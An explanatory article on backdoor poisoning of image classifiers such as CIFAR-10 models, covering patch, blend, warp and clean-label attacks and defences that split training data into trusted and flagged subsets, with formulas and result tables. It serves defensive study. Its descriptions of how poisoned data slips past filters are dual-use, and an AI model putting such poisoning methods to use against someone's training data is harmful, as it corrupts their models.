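# Combining backdoor detection with robust training on trusted and flagged data

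## Backdoor poisoning and the two subsets of a training set

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do so from a training set, a large collection of labelled pictures. The people who build classifiers often gather these pictures from the internet or pay an outside firm to label them. Anyone who can alter part of this data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise works as its owner expects.

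One family of defences splits the training set into a trusted subset, which looks clean, and a flagged subset, which looks suspicious, and then trains on each differently. A simpler defence deletes the flagged subset and trains on the rest. The choice between them depends on how poisoned examples affect training and how many of them a defender can find.

### A patch on 5,000 pictures

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection in this field, has a training set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each, including airplanes and frogs. An attacker could pick 5,000 photographs from the nine classes other than airplanes, paste the same small square into a corner of each, and change their labels to "airplane", the target class. The poison rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, would be 10%. Half of the 10,000 pictures labelled "airplane" would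 then show frogs, trucks, horses and other non-airplanes with the square in the corner.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the label on a picture. The patched frogs are labeled "airplane", but more than 4,000 unpatched frogs are still labeled "frog", so nothing about the animal can account for the label "airplane". Only the patch can, so the model lowers its loss by learning to associate the patch with that label.

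This extra rule barely affects accuracy on ordinary pictures. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the patch attack, pictures the backdoored model as two networks side by side, one that classifies and one that looks for the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first when the second detects the trigger. The attacker cannot add a second network to someone else's model, but poisoned training data teaches a single network both functions. The override doesn't happen without the patch, so an owner who tests the model on held-out pictures sees nothing wrong. In the paper's traffic-sign experiment, which used a yellow Post-it note as a trigger, accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

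*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests a set-up very close to the example above, with CIFAR-10, a 10% poison rate and no defence. The poisoned model classified 94.36% of ordinary test pictures correctly and put 100% of the patched ones in the target class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for a similar network trained on clean CIFAR-10. The set-ups differ in detail, but no one could detect the backdoor from the 94.36% accuracy.

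Nearly all the evidence rests on those two percentages. Here f is the model, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and t is the target class. Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for an ordinary test picture x with true label y. Attack success rate is the probability that f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines it this way, as do most later papers. The condition y ≠ t is needed because, when the target class is airplane, classifying a patched airplane as an airplane doesn't show that the trigger worked. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the experimenter sets aside the 1,000 airplanes, patches the other 9,000 and counts how many the model classifies as airplanes.

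A clean model does not score exactly zero on this test. If it is 94% accurate and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, it labels about 0.7% of those 9,000 pictures as airplanes, so a difference between defences at 0.3% and 0.6% means little. Computing the attack success rate also requires the trigger, which the experimenter has but a real defender lacks. Both metrics are still in use, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports them for CIFAR-10.

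### Altered pictures, altered labels

The patch attack changes both the picture and the label, which makes it a poison-label attack. (The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses the term "dirty-label".) Four attacks of this type recur in the experiments:

- BadNets is the patch itself.
- Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a pattern faintly into the whole picture.
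- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in *WaNet* (2021), adds no pattern at all and instead bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth warp.
- Input-Aware, which the same two researchers had presented in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each picture. Some papers list it as IAB or Dynamic.

False labels can expose a poisoning attack. Turner et al. trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the roughly 300 with the highest loss, and these were visibly mislabelled.

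Clean-label attacks avoid this by changing only pictures that already belong to the target class. The attacker adds the patch to pictures of airplanes and keeps the label "airplane". This is harder because the model can recognise an airplane without the patch. Turner and colleagues found the patch alone nearly useless. Even at 25% poisoning, attack success exceeded 50% for only one of the target classes they tried. Their label-consistent attack (LC, CL or CLB in other papers' tables) therefore first makes the target-class pictures hard for the model to recognise, using small perturbations that a person would overlook, so that the model relies on the patch.

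SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, overlays faint sinusoidal stripes on target-class images and compensates for the weaker association by poisoning more of them. In their tests on handwritten digits, which used a brightness ramp instead of stripes, the attack quickly lost effectiveness once fewer than 20% of the target-class images carried the signal.

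Papers often report the poison rate of a clean-label attack as a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set. With ten equal classes, the attacker can alter at most 10% of the whole set, and a reported rate of "25%" can mean 1,250 of 50,000 images, or 2.5%.

Clean-image attacks change only labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a company that owns its photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. A dishonest labeller chooses a feature that some of the photographs already have and gives all of those the target label. The paper uses photographs taken on cloudy days as an illustration, but its actual trigger is a weighted sum of pixel values in the bottom-right corner that exceeds a threshold. An attacker can later push an image over that threshold with a slight edit. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based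 Poisoned Dataset Separation*, tested two clean-image attacks at a 5% poison rate with no defence. The attacks succeeded 99.2% and 100% of the time. Clean accuracy was 89.9% and 88.6%, slightly below the 91.7% average for the paper's eleven attacks.

### What each side knows and controls

The usual threat model lets the attacker change only the training data. In the version in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the attacker may alter the training set in any way but cannot change the model's structure, its loss function or anything else about training, all of which the defender controls. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, the poison rate or whether the set is poisoned at all.

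Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the victim's model or the rest of its training data. About 50 poisoned samples in a set of some 600,000 face images were still enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

Defenses also differ in what data or models they use besides the suspect training set. Huang and colleagues use nothing else, and neither do Zhu and colleagues. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) adds seed samples, ten images per class that are known to be clean. Xu and colleagues use CLIP, an outside model trained on 400 million image-text pairs that can label images without training on the task. Results that depend on CLIP are not directly comparable with those that use the suspect data alone.

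WaNet and Input-Aware don't fit this threat model well, because in both original papers the attacker trains the model. Wu and colleagues classify them as attacks of that kind. According to Xu and colleagues, such attacks can often work through data alone if the attacker adds "noise" samples. For WaNet, these are correctly labelled pictures with a different, random warp, which train the model to respond only to the exact warp. Nguyen and Tran used 10% poisoned pictures and another 20% noise samples. Two papers that report a defence "against WaNet" may therefore have tested it on rather different training sets.

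### Why filtering alone is a poor bargain

Suppose the defender has some score that ranks all 50,000 pictures by suspicion. The remaining decision is where to cut.

A strict defender trusts only the 25,000 least suspicious pictures. If the score is good, the trusted subset is entirely clean, but the flagged subset holds 20,000 clean pictures along with all 5,000 poisoned ones. Recall, the share of poisoned pictures that are flagged, is 100%, but precision, the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned, is only 20%. Deleting the flagged subset discards four-ninths of the clean data. The discarded clean pictures are not a random sample, because correctly labelled pictures that are hard for the model also tend to look suspicious. If the training set contains no poison, deleting the flagged subset loses good data without any benefit.

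A lenient defender flags 5,000 pictures, of which 4,750 are poisoned. Precision and recall are both 95%, but 250 poisoned pictures remain among the 45,000 trusted ones, a residual poison rate of about 0.56%. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how little poison an attack on CIFAR-10 needs. Four of their six attacks came close to 100% success at a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 pictures, and some strong attacks, including Input-Aware, worked with 50 or 100. The poisoned pictures that a filter misses may be weaker than a random sample of the poison, since the filter removes the most conspicuous examples, but a defender should not rely on this.

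As one step in testing their defence, Zhu and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 and trained on the trusted subset alone.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Clean accuracy, trusted subset only | Attack success, trusted subset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.36% | 100.00% | 93.50% | 10.01% |
| Blend | 94.57% | 99.76% | 93.47% | 76.70% |
| WaNet | 94.21% | 95.84% | 92.92% | 90.97% |
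| Input-Aware | 94.66% | 95.18% | 93.80% | 93.04% |
| Label-consistent | 94.98% | 96.93% | 93.63% | 2.70% |

The filter lowered accuracy by about one point every time, and against three of the five attacks it left the backdoor largely working. This is one filter at one threshold, and others do better, but the pattern is not unique to it. Wu and colleagues tested several defences that rely on filtering, at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, and found that attack success mostly rose with the rate. They attribute this to the filters missing more poisoned pictures when there were more of them.

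### Keeping the flagged pictures

The alternative relies on the fact that a patched photograph of a frog is still a usable picture of a frog, and only its label is false. The defender can therefore keep the picture, discard its label and have the model predict a new one. This is semi-supervised learning, and DivideMix, a method for training on unreliable labels, already worked this way. A strict cut then does much less harm, because a clean picture wrongly left out of the trusted subset loses only its label. Huang and colleagues want as little poison as possible in the trusted subset, and they say explicitly that they do not try to separate poisoned from clean pictures accurately.

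The reasoning is weaker for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned examples already have correct labels. A model that guesses "airplane" for a patched airplane is right, but it also restores the pairing of patch and label that the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason why defences that only reduce their reliance on labels struggle with such attacks.

The defender can also use the flagged subset for unlearning, which trains the model to raise its loss on the flagged pictures so that it loses the link between trigger and target class. This reverses the requirement on the split, because unlearning needs a flagged subset that contains very little except poison. Li and colleagues therefore flag only 1% of the training set, which would be 500 pictures in the running example, and accept that thousands of poisoned pictures stay in the trusted subset.

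Gao and colleagues describe the design of all these defences in terms of how the defender first forms the two subsets, how the subsets change during training, and what the defender does with each. Li and colleagues' defence, ABL, forms its flagged subset early in ordinary training, never revises it, and unlearns it. Huang and colleagues' defence, DBD, first trains at length without labels, then repeatedly redraws the split and uses the flagged pictures unlabelled. Gao and colleagues timed the first stage on CIFAR-10 at 740 seconds for ABL and 30,000 seconds for DBD. Their own defence, ASD, uses its seed samples to start quickly and also revises the split during training. They object to a fixed split because poison that enters the trusted subset at the start stays there, and the damage is hard to undo in later training.

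## What noisy-label learning offers, and where poisoned data breaks it

Most wrong labels are accidents, and *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists poor pictures, experts' mistakes, disagreement between annotators and accidental clicks among the causes. Noisy-label learning tries to train an accurate model despite such errors. Researchers had already found ways to split a training set into trusted and suspect examples and use both. Most of their methods assume that a network learns wrong labels late, but it can learn a strong trigger, and the false labels that go with it, very early.

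### DivideMix, step by step

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, combined several earlier ideas into one procedure, which still serves as the model for many later methods. It starts with a warm-up. Two networks with different random starting weights train on all the data, using the labels as given, for ten passes (epochs) through CIFAR-10. The loss is cross-entropy:

ℓ = −log p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to label y for picture x. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The warm-up is short because a network that trains long enough can memorise any set of labels, including wrong ones.

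Each network then computes its loss on every training picture, and DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the 50,000 values. Statisticians call this a two-component Gaussian mixture. One curve covers the low losses and the other the high ones. If the low curve accounts for a share π₁ of the pictures and has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the high curve has π₂, μ₂ and σ₂, the probability that a picture with loss ℓ belongs to the low curve is

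w = π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) / [π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂)]

where N is the height of a bell curve at ℓ. DivideMix treats w as the probability that the label is clean. Pictures with w of at least 0.5 go into the trusted subset and the rest into the flagged subset.

Each network trains on the split made by the other. If a network used its own split, a mislabeled example in the trusted subset would stay there, because training on it would lower its loss and make it look cleaner in the next epoch. The two networks start from different weights and see the data in a different order, so they make different mistakes and can filter out some of each other's. Co-teaching, an earlier method, also trains two networks. Each picks the low-loss examples in every small batch for the other to learn from, and neither uses the high-loss examples.

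DivideMix does use them. For a trusted picture, it blends the given label y with the network's own prediction p, averaged over two randomly altered copies of the picture:

ȳ = w·y + (1 − w)·p

For a flagged picture, it replaces the label with the average of both networks' predictions. It then sharpens both kinds of label. At the settings used for CIFAR-10, it squares each class probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so a guess of 70% frog and 30% cat becomes 84% frog and 16% cat.

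The last step is MixMatch, a semi-supervised training method from 2019. It pairs each picture with another from the same batch, drawn at random from either subset, and trains on a weighted average of the two:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

The labels mix in the same proportion. The weight λ is random but never below 0.5, so the mixed picture stays closer to x₁. The total loss is

L = L(trusted) + u·L(flagged) + L(balance)

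The trusted part uses cross-entropy, and the flagged part uses squared error, which has an upper limit that restricts the damage a bad guess can do. The balance term discourages the network from putting every picture in one class. The weight on the flagged part, u, was chosen from 0, 25, 50 and 150 using a small validation set. A defender who distrusts all of the data may not have such a set.

This works very well on random errors. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures a random wrong label. Ordinary training reached 79.9% accuracy at its best epoch, and DivideMix reached 95.1%. ProMix, a method from 2022, reached 97.0%, so random errors on this dataset now leave little room for improvement. Noisy labels remain an active research subject, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveys them alongside other data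 problems such as very rare classes.

### Why low loss usually means a correct label

DivideMix and co-teaching both rely on the small-loss rule, which treats a low training loss as a sign that a label is correct. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves when the rule holds, and the CIFAR-10 example from the previous section shows why.

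Suppose the 5,000 false "airplane" labels were accidents and none of the pictures had a patch. One in nine non-airplanes would be labelled "airplane", and a network couldn't tell from a picture of a frog whether it was one of them. At best, the network would predict frog with probability 8/9 and airplane with probability 1/9. Its loss on a frog labelled "airplane" would be −log(1/9), or 2.2. Its loss on a real airplane, which always has the right label, would be zero. A defender could sort the "airplane" pictures by loss and find the mislabelled frogs at the top.

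The theorem assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on a picture's true class. It also requires correct labels to dominate, so that the share of frogs labelled "frog" is larger than the share of frogs with any other single label, and larger than the share of any other class labelled "frog". Under these conditions, the network that minimises the expected loss gives correctly labelled pictures a lower loss than mislabelled ones with the same label. A network close to this ideal also ranks them correctly, and in the example its predicted probabilities can be off by up to 0.44. Gui and colleagues recommend ranking pictures within each label, because losses under different labels may not be comparable.

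With the patch back in place, one frog in nine still has the label "airplane", so correct labels still dominate. But the chance of a false label now depends on the picture, and is 100% for a frog with the patch and zero for a frog without it. The theorem does not cover this case. The ideal network labels every patched frog "airplane" with certainty, so its loss is zero on patched frogs, as it is on real airplanes. A better-trained network would therefore not help the defender.

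### How early a network learns the trigger

The small-loss rule could still work if the network learned the trigger late and the defender measured the losses before then. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated the timing for a simple two-layer network with two classes. Each picture contains one of K features that reveal its class, and the attacker overwrites a piece of background with the trigger. Dividing their two learning times gives

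(time to learn the trigger) / (time to learn the features) ≈ (n − m)/(m·K) × (‖u‖/‖v‖)³

where m of the n training pictures are poisoned, ‖u‖ is the strength of an ordinary feature and ‖v‖ is the strength of the trigger. Each ordinary feature appears in only one picture out of K, but every poisoned picture contains the same trigger, and this gives the trigger a head start. With 100 features, a trigger as strong as a feature and a 10% poison rate, the ratio is 0.09, so the network learns the trigger about eleven times sooner. At a 0.1% poison rate, it learns the trigger ten times later. Doubling the strength of the trigger makes learning it eight times faster. The formula leaves out constants and image noise, so it cannot predict the epoch at which a real network picks up a patch, but it does explain why strong and common triggers come first and why weak or rare ones can come late.

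Li, Socher and Hoi encountered a milder version of this problem. In one test, they deliberately confused similar classes, such as labelling deer as horses, with 40% noise. After the usual warm-up, the network had fitted these errors so confidently that most losses were close to zero, and the mixture model could not separate clean labels from wrong ones. They solved this by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out. This can help when clean and wrong labels have similar losses, but if the poisoned pictures have the lowest losses of all, spreading the losses out does not change their order.

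### Three pictures in the mixture model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the network has already learned during the warm-up to connect the patch with "airplane". The low curve covers 85% of the pictures, with a mean loss of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The high curve covers the other 15%, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Picture | Given label | Probability of that label | Loss | w | Subset |
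|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with the patch | airplane | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.996 | trusted |
| Clear picture of a frog | frog | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.996 | trusted |
| Frog half hidden by leaves | frog | 0.20 | 1.61 | almost 0 | flagged |

The patched frog enters the trusted subset with its false label. Label refinement was meant to catch such errors, but the network also predicts "airplane", so the refined label is more than 99.99% airplane. The second network offers little protection because it has learned the same patch from the same pictures.

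The half-hidden frog is a hard clean example, a correctly labelled picture that is hard for the network to classify, and DivideMix discards its label. If the two networks' average guess is 50% cat, 20% frog, 15% deer and 15% bird, sharpening turns this into 75% cat and 12% frog, and the network trains on a wrong label that DivideMix created. Cordeiro and Carneiro warn that hard clean examples look like mislabelled ones even when the errors are accidental. The problem is worse with poisoned data because the mixture model always fits two curves, and if the poisoned pictures fall under the low-loss curve, those under the high-loss curve are mostly hard clean examples.

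Small-loss selection also tends to favour large classes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, corrupted 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels in a way that gave one class 27,634 of the 50,000 pictures. After the warm-up, most of the pictures that looked cleanest came from that class. They limit how many pictures each class can contribute. Their data had no trigger, but a poison-label attack also enlarges one class. In the running example, 10,000 pictures have the label "airplane" and each other class has about 4,400. A quota would reduce the number of trusted "airplanes", but half of the candidates with that label would still be poisoned, and their losses would be as low as those of the real airplanes.

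### Does a different loss function help?

Another way to deal with wrong labels is to change the loss so that they have less influence on training. Symmetric cross-entropy is one such loss. Write the given label as a list q with a 1 for class y and a 0 for every other class. Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, which reduces to −log p(y|x), since every other term is multiplied by zero. Swapping p and q gives the reverse term:

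−Σ pₖ log qₖ

For class y, log 1 is zero. For every other class, log 0 is minus infinity, so the method substitutes a finite number, −C. This leaves C times the total probability of the other classes, which is

C(1 − p(y|x))

Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the ordinary and the reverse term:

a·[−log p(y|x)] + b·C(1 − p(y|x))

Ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as p(y|x) approaches zero, but the reverse term never exceeds C. During training, both terms push up the network's raw score for class y. Writing p for p(y|x), the push is 1 − p for ordinary cross-entropy and C·p(1 − p) for the reverse term. A label with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99 from the ordinary term but only about 0.01·C from the reverse term, so the reverse term does little to make the network fit very improbable labels. The reverse term pushes hardest at p = 0.5, so it still helps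 the network learn a poisoned label whose probability is already near 0.5.

With C = 2, the reverse term equals the absolute difference between prediction and label, summed over the classes. Cordeiro and Carneiro report that training on absolute error alone tolerates noise but tends to underfit, which is a reason to keep some ordinary cross-entropy in the loss.

Symmetric cross-entropy changes how the data is split very little. Both of its terms fall as p(y|x) rises, so it ranks pictures in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy. With C = 4, the reverse terms for the three pictures in the table are 0.08, 0.40 and 3.20, and the patched frog still has the lowest loss. The spacing between losses is different, which can shift the point where the mixture model divides the pictures, but no threshold on this loss can flag the patched frog while trusting the clear one.

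A noise-robust training loss can sometimes stop a backdoor. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) tests this on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset with 100 poisoned pictures, or 0.2% of the training set. A small local trigger worked almost every time on networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy or with generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. It never worked on networks trained with the paper's own loss, which gradually reduces the network's ability to fit the data during training. The paper attributes this to the small number of poisoned examples. A rare trigger that the network learns late resembles ordinary label noise, so the result may not carry over to a 10% poison rate.

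### Tests on backdoored data

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends co-teaching as a practical defence, on the grounds that networks picking low-loss examples for each other will train mostly on clean data. A search found no experiment that runs either co-teaching or DivideMix on its own on a backdoored training set, though one may exist. Huang and colleagues tried different noisy-label methods inside their defence, DBD, but only after DBD had learned image features without labels.

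The closest test is in Liu's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks under Data Corruption*. Liu tested self-paced learning, which drops the highest-loss examples from each batch, as co-teaching does, but with one network instead of two. Liu also tested PRL (provable robust learning), which keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities are closest to their labels. There were two attacks, both with several target classes. The patch attack put a 3×3 checkerboard in the corner of the picture, and the blend attack mixed in a fixed noise pattern at 10% strength. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 test pictures that each model classified correctly, so higher is better.

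| Training method | Patch, 15% poison | Patch, 25% poison | Blend, 15% poison | Blend, 25% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Self-paced learning | 34.6% | 10.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| PRL | 81.7% | 45.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training only | 66.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| Self-paced, with adversarial training | 77.6% | 22.2% | 74.8% | 52.4% |
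| PRL, with adversarial training | 80.2% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Small-loss selection alone failed in most cases, and it also reduced clean accuracy. Against the patch at 15% poison, self-paced learning lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 77.4%, probably in part because it discarded hard clean examples. PRL almost entirely withstood the patch at 15% but not the blend, and its result for the patch at 25% varied widely between measurements (standard deviation 25 points). A defender who tested PRL only on the easier attack would have trusted it far too much. The figures for triggered pictures measure accuracy rather than attack success, since a model can misclassify a triggered picture without choosing the attacker's label, but an accuracy of 2% leaves little doubt that the attack worked.

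*DP-InstaHide* (2021) separately tests one component of DivideMix, mixup, which MixMatch uses to average pairs of pictures. The attacker patched pictures from the target class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time when a tenth of that class was patched, and 98.3% of the time when all of it was. Mixup helped in the milder case but did little in the severe one. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another instead of averaging them, reduced the 98.3% to 14.1%. MixMatch's averaging is therefore not a sufficient defence if the split has failed.

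### BadLabel

BadLabel, an attack designed by Zhang, Song and colleagues, shows that deliberately chosen label errors can defeat the mixture model even without a trigger. The attacker trains a network on the correctly labelled data for 120 epochs and records which class the network scores lowest for each picture across training. They then relabel the pictures with the lowest of these scores as those classes. The attacker changes only the labels, and aims to lower overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

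Random errors are scattered among correct labels, but BadLabel's errors form clusters far from the boundaries between classes. Networks learn these errors first. In a test with 40% BadLabel errors, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones at epoch 5, and by epoch 10 the two groups were nearly impossible to tell apart. The table gives each method's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images at its best epoch.

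| Training method | 40% random errors | 20% BadLabel | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 76.8% | 58.8% | 39.6% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 80.4% | 56.8% | 14.4% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 84.8% | 58.4% | 28.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 92.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% |

At a 40% error rate, DivideMix loses its advantage over ordinary training. At 60% it does considerably worse, as expected if it treats wrong labels as clean and discards correct ones. These error rates are much higher than those of most backdoor attacks.

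The same researchers proposed Robust DivideMix to counter BadLabel. After the warm-up, it shifts all the labels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. This raises the loss more for BadLabel's wrong labels than for correct ones, so the wrong labels again have higher losses and the method can pick out a mostly clean trusted subset. In later epochs, it stops shifting the labels and checks how quickly a mixture model converges on two groups. If the model converges slowly, the losses do not separate well, so the method keeps its previous split.

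With 80% random errors, Robust DivideMix reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the original DivideMix. On CIFAR-100 with 20% BadLabel errors, it did no better than the original. Zhang, Song and colleagues did not test it on backdoors, and it might not work against them because it relies on wrong labels being easy to disturb. A patch that appears in thousands of pictures gives the network a consistent feature to associate with the wrong label, which could make that label harder to disturb.

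### When the small-loss rule works again

The rule works again if the model that computes the losses has not learned the link between trigger and label. Such a model would treat a frog with a patch like any other frog. It might give "airplane" a probability of 0.01, so the loss would be 4.6, and the mixture model from the earlier example would flag the picture. DivideMix would then discard the false label, and the networks would probably guess the correct one, "frog". The half-hidden frog would still end up in the flagged subset.

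Treating low-loss examples as trusted filters out poisoned data only when its label is false. In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so a model that ignores the patch may give the poisoned picture a low loss, which would put it in the trusted set.

One way to get such a model is self-supervised learning, which learns to represent pictures without looking at their labels. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) uses this to group pictures by content, then filters or relabels those whose labels do not fit. DBD starts from the same idea, while ASD relies on its seed samples. Another option is adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures with small worst-case changes and so makes it harder for the network to rely on a faint pattern. In Liu's tests at 15% poison, adding self-paced selection to adversarial training raised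 accuracy on patched pictures from 66.6% to 77.6%, so the small-loss rule was useful again. At 25% poison, however, it lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 22.2%.

Features learned without labels can also encode the trigger. Liu trained a feature extractor on the backdoored pictures plus clean unlabelled ones from CIFAR-100, then fitted a final layer with PRL, using labels for only a fifth of the backdoored set. At 15% poison, this model classified 83.7% of patched pictures and 82.8% of blended ones correctly. At 25%, its accuracy on patched pictures dropped to 26.9%, which suggests that the final layer had learned to use features that encode the patch. Limiting how strongly that layer could respond to any one direction in the features raised accuracy to 80.8%, but at 45% poison it was only 32.9% even with this limit.

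## Dividing the data: which signal to use and where to cut

The small-loss rule fails on backdoored data because the model that computes the losses has usually learned the trigger already. Most of the methods below use this by letting a model learn the backdoor, then looking for pictures whose representation depends on the patch, or whose labels the model can fit without recognising the animal. Each method gives every picture a score, and the defender still has to choose the cutoff between trusted and flagged pictures.

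### Measuring a split

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned, recall is the share of poisoned pictures that are flagged, and the residual poison rate is the share of the trusted subset that is still poisoned. Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is a poor guide here because it counts a missed poisoned picture and a wrongly flagged clean one as equally bad. The strict cut described earlier caught all the poison but has an F1 score of 33%, while the lenient cut scores 95% even though the 250 poisoned pictures it missed could be enough for an attack.

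Detection papers often call recall the "true positive rate" and report it with the false positive rate, the share of clean pictures that the defender flags. Even when the false positive rate is low, most of the flagged pictures can be clean if few pictures are poisoned. With 100% recall and a false positive rate of 2%, precision is 85% at a poison rate of 10%, but 34% at 1% and 5% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a defender with 50,000 training pictures flags 50 poisoned pictures and about 1,000 clean ones.

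### Sensitivity to image transformations

A trigger often stops working if someone rotates or shifts the picture. Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, turned this weakness into a score:

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

Here f(x) is the network's representation of picture x, the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer, and τ is a random rotation followed by a shift. In a backdoored network, the representation of a patched frog depends mostly on the patch, so it lies close to those of other patched pictures. Rotation moves the patch out of its corner, so the network stops responding to it and the representation moves close to those of the other frogs. The representation of an unpatched frog moves much less.

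To compute the score, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data for two epochs, without the usual random crops and flips, which would weaken the trigger. Two epochs were enough for the trigger to work on more than 90% of the poisoned training pictures. The defender then ranks all the pictures by score and labels the lowest 20% as trusted, the highest 5% as flagged, and the remaining 75% as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, this gives 10,000 trusted, 2,500 flagged and 37,500 uncertain pictures.

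D-ST trains a new network from scratch. It first learns features using the labels of only the trusted pictures, then fits the final layer to the trusted pictures while slightly raising its loss on the flagged ones. D-BR starts from a backdoored network and alternates between one epoch of unlearning the flagged pictures and one epoch of relearning the trusted ones.

Leaving most of the data undecided makes each cut safer. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the poison-label attacks altered 4,500 pictures, and the flagged subset could hold at most 56% of them. The rest do little harm as long as they fall into the uncertain group and not the trusted one. In one check, about five of the 10,000 trusted pictures were poisoned (0.05%). The clean-label attacks altered only 500 pictures, so at least 80% of the flagged subset was clean. D-BR still reduced the success rate of both clean-label attacks tested to below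 1%.

Detecting clean-label attacks took an extra step. When the patch on an airplane stops working, the network still classifies the picture as an airplane, so the representation moves only a short distance. As a result, the scores of poisoned and clean pictures overlapped at first. Chen and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the network to push the average representations of different classes apart. This also widened the gap between patched and unpatched pictures of the target class, from 0.25 to 4.96 on their measure, and the scores then separated.

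In one comparison of signals, D-BR and its two cuts stayed fixed and only the score changed. With symmetric cross-entropy, the score that DBD uses, the attack success rate stayed higher than clean accuracy for the patch, Blend and label-consistent attacks. The early-training loss from ABL worked better but left Blend with a 24.7% success rate. Transformation sensitivity brought the success rates of all four attacks below 0.5%.

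The score is useful only if the transformation disrupts the trigger. Flipping a picture twice, for example, doesn't, because it restores the original. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that rotation and shifting will disrupt it.

### Confusion training

A defender with some clean pictures can make the backdoor easier to detect by damaging everything else the model has learned. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) do this with deliberately wrong labels, a method they call confusion training.

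The defender first trains a model on the suspect data as usual. Training then continues on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data and keeps its labels. The other, the confusion batch, comes from the known clean pictures, and each picture in it gets a random wrong label. The combined loss is

L = [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(confusion batch)] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the confusion batch has more weight. The method draws new wrong labels at every step, because the model could otherwise memorise them.

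A clean frog might appear as a truck in one step and a cat in the next, so the model can no longer rely on the animal to predict the label. None of the confusion pictures has the patch, so they leave the link between the patch and "airplane" intact. At the end, the defender flags a picture if the model's prediction matches its label. The model still classifies a patched frog as "airplane", the attacker's label, but it usually gets an ordinary frog wrong.

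This reverses the usual treatment of hard clean examples. A frog half hidden by leaves has a high loss, so DivideMix flags it, but confusion training marks it as trusted because the model can't fit its label. The method can also detect clean-label poison, such as a correctly labeled airplane with a patch added, because the model can still predict the label from the patch when it can no longer recognize airplanes.

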